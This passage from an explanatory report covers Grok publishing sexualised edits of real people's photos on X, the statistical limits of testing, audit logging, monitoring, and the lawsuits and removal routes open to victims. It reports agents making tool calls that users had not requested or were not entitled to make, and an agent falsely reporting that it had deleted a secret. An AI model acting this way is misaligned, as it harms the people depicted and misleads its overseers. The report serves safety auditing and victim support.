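| 0 of 29 | 9.8% | 15,700 |
| 0 of 48 | 6.1% | 9,700 |
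| 0 of 520 | 0.57% | 920 |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0.1% | 160 |

The true numbers could be much lower, because each row shows the worst case that the test can't rule out. There would also be fewer people than images if strangers targeted the same person repeatedly, as they did Julie Yukari. But most targeted edits show one person, so even the last row could mean more than a hundred people a day. The team would need about 480,000 clean trials to bring the worst case down to one image a day. Testing before release can't rule out such edits at this scale, so the operator has to keep checking afterwards.

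### What to log

When Rosa complains about an edit, an investigator should be able to find out who asked for it and why the software allowed it. If she had let a friend's account crop her photograph, the record might look like this:

```
request:     58213, by mention, 14:02:11
invoker:     account 7731
object:      photo 412
owner:       account 2090
action:      crop
right used:  permission 88
source:      granted by account 2090 on 3 December
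decision:    allowed, policy version 14
output:      post 99120 and its image file
```

The log line easiest to leave out is the source of the right. Without it, the log shows only that the agent's account could edit pictures, which is true of every request. The output line should cover the image file as well as the post, because on X a picture often stayed available at its direct address after the post was removed. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) recommends that tests of document workflows also specify who approved an action and for what purpose. Both are worth logging when a person has to confirm an edit.

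The platform must fill in these lines from its own records. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent reported that it had deleted a secret, but its owner could still see the email in the mailbox. *μ-Bench* (2026) tested voice agents shared by two or three people, with tools that accepted the agent's statement of who was speaking. Depending on the agent, 22% to 72% of the sessions included a tool call that the speaker had not requested or had no right to make. Many of those sessions still ended with the right result, so the problem would not have shown up in a log of results alone.

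The log should include reads of private records, as well as refused calls, because these may reveal someone probing for a weakness. If one company's agent can trigger another's, both should log the same request number. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that answer to different parties, requires that each party be able to verify independently who decided what.

Such a log is sensitive because it shows who asked about whom. Operators should limit who can read it and set a date for deleting it.

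### Checking after release

Complaints and keyword searches find only the failures that somebody notices or expects. A random sample of public outputs can find others, but how many it finds depends on which outputs the operator samples. In the Delft study, confirmed sexualised edits made up about 0.075% of all conversations with Grok, so a random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about two. A random sample of 3,000 conversations with images would contain about 90. An operator should sample image replies separately and keep a smaller sample of text replies to catch false or insulting answers.

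Software can label most of the sample if people check some of the outputs it passed and some of those it flagged. If reviewers find no mistakes among 300 passed outputs, up to 1% of the rest may still be harmful, or 500 in a batch of 50,000.

A sample of sessions can also help the team estimate the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen so far. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on that chance. The method was tested on 4,961 real coding-agent sessions where the true answer was known. The simpler Good–Turing estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 3,000 sessions include six such types, the chance of a new type in the next session is about 0.2%.

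Some harms are visible only to the person affected. A reviewer might approve a picture of a woman who looks pregnant, as in the videos of Katie Notopoulos, or a reply that gives someone's real address. The reporting form should therefore be open to people without an account, and the team should turn each confirmed report into a new test. Reports will still undercount the harm, because many people never learn that an agent has altered their picture.

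The team should rerun the grid whenever the model, the tools or the policy changes, because a newer model is not necessarily safer. In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*) repeated their spring tests of fake election images on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company.

### What outside auditors can see

Outsiders can test a summonable agent by sending their own requests, collecting its public replies and reading any code the operator has published. Siu and colleagues examined the code of four open-source programs that connect models to chat channels, including OpenClaw, and found that none gave the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of the sender's permissions. One kept such an identifier but dropped it before the text reached the model.

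An outsider testing a closed system cannot tell whether a permission check blocked a request or the model happened to decline it. The difference matters because the model may accept the same request later. Outsiders also can't see private use of an app, most refused requests, or posts that the platform removed before they looked. The Delft researchers, for example, could sample only what Grok's public replies page showed them.

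Companies often publish safety figures without the counts needed to interpret them. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures when neither the number of trials nor a rounding rule is given.

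An operator could close much of this gap by letting an auditor pick request numbers at random and read the matching log entries, with names removed. The auditor could then see whether the same permission check ran on every route, including for requests that never produced a public post.

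## Who answers in law and what affected people can do

A log can show who asked Grok for a picture and which account published it, but a court has to decide whether the person who asked, Grok's operator or both are legally responsible. If a stranger asks for a sexual fake of a dancer, the stranger chooses whom to target and how to alter the dancer's image, and the operator supplies the model that makes the picture and the account that posts it.

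### A neutral tool, or the company's own picture

xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and now operates as SpaceXSI. On 14 July it sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he had broken its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026), the case is one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user over explicit material.

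*xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (Tech Brew, 2026) reports that xAI's complaint called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and accused the man of writing misleading prompts. The company made a similar argument in a November statement, after two states had sued it. It blamed people who had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026).

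The July suit is about a contract between xAI and one user. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the company complains of "significant legal risk and reputational damage", which are its own losses, not those of the people in the pictures. If xAI wins, it will have shown that the user broke the contract, but the people in the pictures could still argue that xAI wronged them too.

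Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, makes that argument in a complaint of 18 November. She alleges that several accounts asked Grok for sexual pictures under a photograph of her in a fur coat and hijab, and that Grok posted them. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes her central claim, that a prompt is only "a request for material". She says xAI and X Corp. made the material themselves and published it from their own account.

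The tool argument is more persuasive for the private Grok app than for pictures that @grok itself publishes. SpaceXSI also says its software screens every prompt and checks every output, which the maker of an ordinary photo editor does not do.

### Why authorship matters under Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a stranger makes a fake of the dancer with his own software and posts it on X, she can sue him, but Section 230 will defeat most claims against X for hosting it.

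The protection does not cover a company's own content. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of that information. A picture can therefore have two creators, and the stranger's part in making it does not automatically protect the operator.

The phrase "neutral tool" appears in earlier cases, including a 2008 ruling on the housing site Roommates.com. A federal appeals court held that the site could be liable for discriminatory questions that it required users to answer, but not for what users wrote in an open comment box. Grok fits neither part of that ruling well. Its prompt box is as open as a comment box, but Grok produces a picture the user did not have instead of publishing the user's own words.

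Screening prompts does not by itself make a company an author. Congress wrote Section 230 partly so that websites could moderate content without becoming liable for everything they missed.

A 2026 ruling in *Bouck v. Meta* helps the plaintiffs a little. They alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated the text and images in advertisements on its platforms. The judge let claims go ahead on the theory that such tools can make a platform a "creator" of unlawful content. The US law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the judge found these allegations stronger than those in an earlier case, where the plaintiffs said only that Meta's tools had adjusted an advertisement's appearance to attract attention.

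The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so nobody has yet had to prove what Meta's tools did. As Katten points out, the decision does not bind other courts, and the appeals court may never endorse it.

In one way, Grok's replies are an easier case for plaintiffs than those advertisements, because the company's own account posts them. But a user who types "remove her clothes" has asked for what makes the picture unlawful, so xAI can argue that the unlawful part came from the user. Even if a court denies xAI Section 230 protection, the plaintiffs still have to prove that the company broke the law.

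### The main US cases

The descriptions of what happened in these cases are allegations. The latest steps concern where and how the cases will proceed, not who made the pictures.

| Case | Filed in 2026 | Main claim | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | 15 January, New York | Grok altered photographs of her, some from her childhood, into sexual images | In July a judge refused to delay a transfer to Texas |
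| California class action | 23 January, San José | xAI designed Grok defectively and misused people's likenesses | In September a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas |
| Al-Khatahtbeh | 18 November, Northern California | The companies created and distributed sexual images of her | Complaint filed |
| Virginia | 23 November, Richmond | The companies misled consumers about their safeguards | Complaint filed |
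| Oregon | 23 November, Multnomah County | The same, and offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful | Complaint filed |

St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, says that xAI did not remove the images after she asked it to, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). xAI moved her case to federal court and sued her in Texas on the same day, saying that she had agreed to bring any lawsuit there, as NewsNation's *Mother of Elon Musk’s child sues his AI company* reports. In July, a federal judge refused to pause the transfer of what appears to be her case, while a petition to a higher court was still pending, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026), which does not name the plaintiff. In August, xAI asked the Texas court to let its suit against her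 continue (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

xAI tried to use the same clause to move the California class action out of the state. The first plaintiff alleges that she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and woke to find that Grok had published a version showing her in a bikini. She says the image stayed up for three days while she missed work trying to have it removed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Four people now bring the case under pseudonyms. xAI argued that the three who use X had clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had not shown what each of them saw or agreed to, as KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports. The judge kept the case in California (Law360's *Grok-Maker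 Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

The terms users accept can therefore affect the people in the pictures as well as those who request them. Someone who posts a selfie on X may have agreed to sue in Texas if the company's agent later alters it. Al-Khatahtbeh says she never accepted xAI's terms, but she has an X account, so X may argue that she also agreed to sue in Texas.

### What the two states gain and lose

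Virginia and Oregon rely on consumer protection law, accusing the companies of making false statements about their own safeguards. Section 230 does not protect a company's own words, so this approach largely avoids the question of who authored the pictures. In 2025, the Richmond court where Virginia has now sued held that Section 230 did not bar Virginia's similar claims against TikTok, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office. That ruling is encouraging for Virginia, but the court has not yet considered how it applies to Grok.

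Virginia objects in particular to X's January announcement that it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. The state calls this misleading because people could still make such images in the separate app and website. It also alleges that limiting edits to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable", as OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports.

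The two sides also disagree about what the companies' reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation show. xAI cites 73,604 reports in 2026 and 52,222 suspended accounts as evidence that it enforces its rules. Oregon alleges that xAI had submitted more than 135,000 reports since the start of 2025, but that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of them because the rest lacked necessary information. If Oregon is right, the number of reports is a poor measure of how well the company helps the police.

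Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation. Oregon's law allows up to $25,000, and the state wants the court to count each misleading statement or omission separately (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Both states also want court orders restraining the companies' future conduct.

However, a consumer case is a poor fit for the person depicted. Virginia's attorney general says he is acting for the "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X" and were misled about its safety. A depicted woman who has never used X did not read its safety assurances. She would benefit if a court ordered better safeguards, but the civil penalties would not compensate her.

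### Laws aimed at the tool

Minnesota tried to avoid the authorship question by regulating the tool. Its law took effect on 1 August 2026 and forbids website operators and developers from letting users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photograph of an identifiable person. The state can seek $500,000 for each violation.

xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law restricts free speech, and the US Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, but left the constitutional questions for later. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* reports that xAI had said it would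 suspend features for users in Minnesota.

Four weeks after that victory, on 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order is temporary, and xAI's challenge is still undecided.

The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026 into whether X met its duty to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok's features to its service in the EU. X can break that duty even if users created every picture, because the duty concerns the design of the service. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Months later, KQED mentioned the European investigations but reported no outcome.

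In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Separately, it has been a crime since February to create or request a fake sexual image of an adult without that person's consent. Because the offence covers requests, a stranger who tags Grok to ask for such an image cannot escape liability by saying that the software made it. The government has also proposed banning the supply of nudification tools.

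### Why copyright worked when privacy reports did not

Most people in these pictures want them removed before they want anyone punished. Whether a platform removes them can depend on the reason given in the request. In a 2024 experiment for *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all the images in the copyright group within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

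The sample was small, but chance cannot explain a gap that wide. By the calculation used for testing agents, zero removals in 25 independent reports is compatible with a true removal rate of up to about 11%. For the copyright reports, the true rate was probably at least 89%. The people in the images did not exist, so X may respond differently when the victim is well known or the picture is spreading quickly.

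X had a legal reason to treat the two kinds of report differently. Section 230 does not protect websites from copyright claims. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects them from damages for what users post, but only if they remove material promptly after a valid notice. Ignoring a copyright owner's notice could therefore be expensive for X, while ignoring a report from someone shown in an intimate image posted by a user usually was not.

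Congress has since narrowed that gap with the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act also covers realistic fakes. The person has to identify the image, state that they did not consent to its publication, and provide a signature and contact details, but does not have to own any rights in it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

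The complaints about X's removals in January 2026 predate this duty, so they can't be used to judge whether it works, but they do help identify what to test. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that after she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. A tester should therefore check each removal from a second account and try the image's direct address.

### Which route fits which picture

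| Route | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act request | The person shown, or someone acting for them | Covers nudity and sexual acts, so most bikini edits fall outside it |
| Copyright notice | The owner of the original photograph, often the photographer | X may answer that the owner licensed it to modify the picture |
| Report under X's own rules | Anyone | X decides whether its rules forbid the picture |
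| Blocking, or making an account private | The account holder | Does not remove existing copies or protect pictures that other people post |

Copyright is less dependable against Grok than it was in the 2024 experiment. If a photographer posts a portrait on X and Grok alters it, X can argue that the licence he gave it covers the edit, which would then not infringe his copyright. X would have no such licence from him if a stranger had uploaded the portrait without permission. X might also struggle to claim copyright law's protection for websites, because that protection covers material stored at a user's direction, and Grok makes the picture itself and posts it from the company's own account.

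The depicted person may also be unable to send the notice. Julie Yukari's fiancé, for example, probably owned the copyright in the photograph he took of her. Someone who took a selfie can send the notice themselves.

Some harms fit none of the legal categories well. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that Grok removed her hijab and, in other images, wrote a racial slur and a derogatory word on her forehead. A picture of her without a hijab may contain no nudity, and a filter for revealing clothing could let it through. She asks the court to order the companies to delete every sexually explicit image of her, refuse requests to undress identifiable people and remove reported material within 72 hours. Such an order could still leave the picture without the hijab online, unless the court accepted her argument that removing the hijab was part of the sexualisation.

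Suppose a stranger has Grok post a fake nude of the dancer under the photographer's portrait. She could take these steps:

1. Record the addresses of the picture and of the post that requested it, the account names and the time. She should do this at once, because the request may soon disappear. If the picture showed a child, she should note its address and report it without saving a copy.
2. Send X a removal request under the Take It Down Act and keep proof of the time, since the 48 hours run from a valid request.
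3. Ask the photographer to send a copyright notice as well.
4. Check from another account whether the picture has gone, and complain to the Federal Trade Commission if X misses the deadline.
5. Go to the police or a lawyer if she wants to pursue the stranger or the company.

If the fake showed her in a bikini, the second step would probably fail. She would then depend on X's rules, the photographer's help or a lawsuit, although the picture might embarrass her just as much.

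Suing over such a picture is slow, and the law varies from state to state. Al-Khatahtbeh relies on a California statute that, according to her complaint, allows between $1,500 and $50,000 per violation without proof of actual loss, and up to $250,000 if the defendant acted maliciously. In January 2026, the US Senate passed the Defiance Act, which would give victims nationwide a right to sue over sexually explicit fakes.

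To bring a claim against the stranger, the dancer also needs the stranger's name. X may have only an email address and the IP addresses the account logged in from, and she would usually need a court order to get them. If the stranger has deleted the request and X has kept no record linking it to Grok's reply, she may be able to prove that Grok published the picture but not who asked for it.
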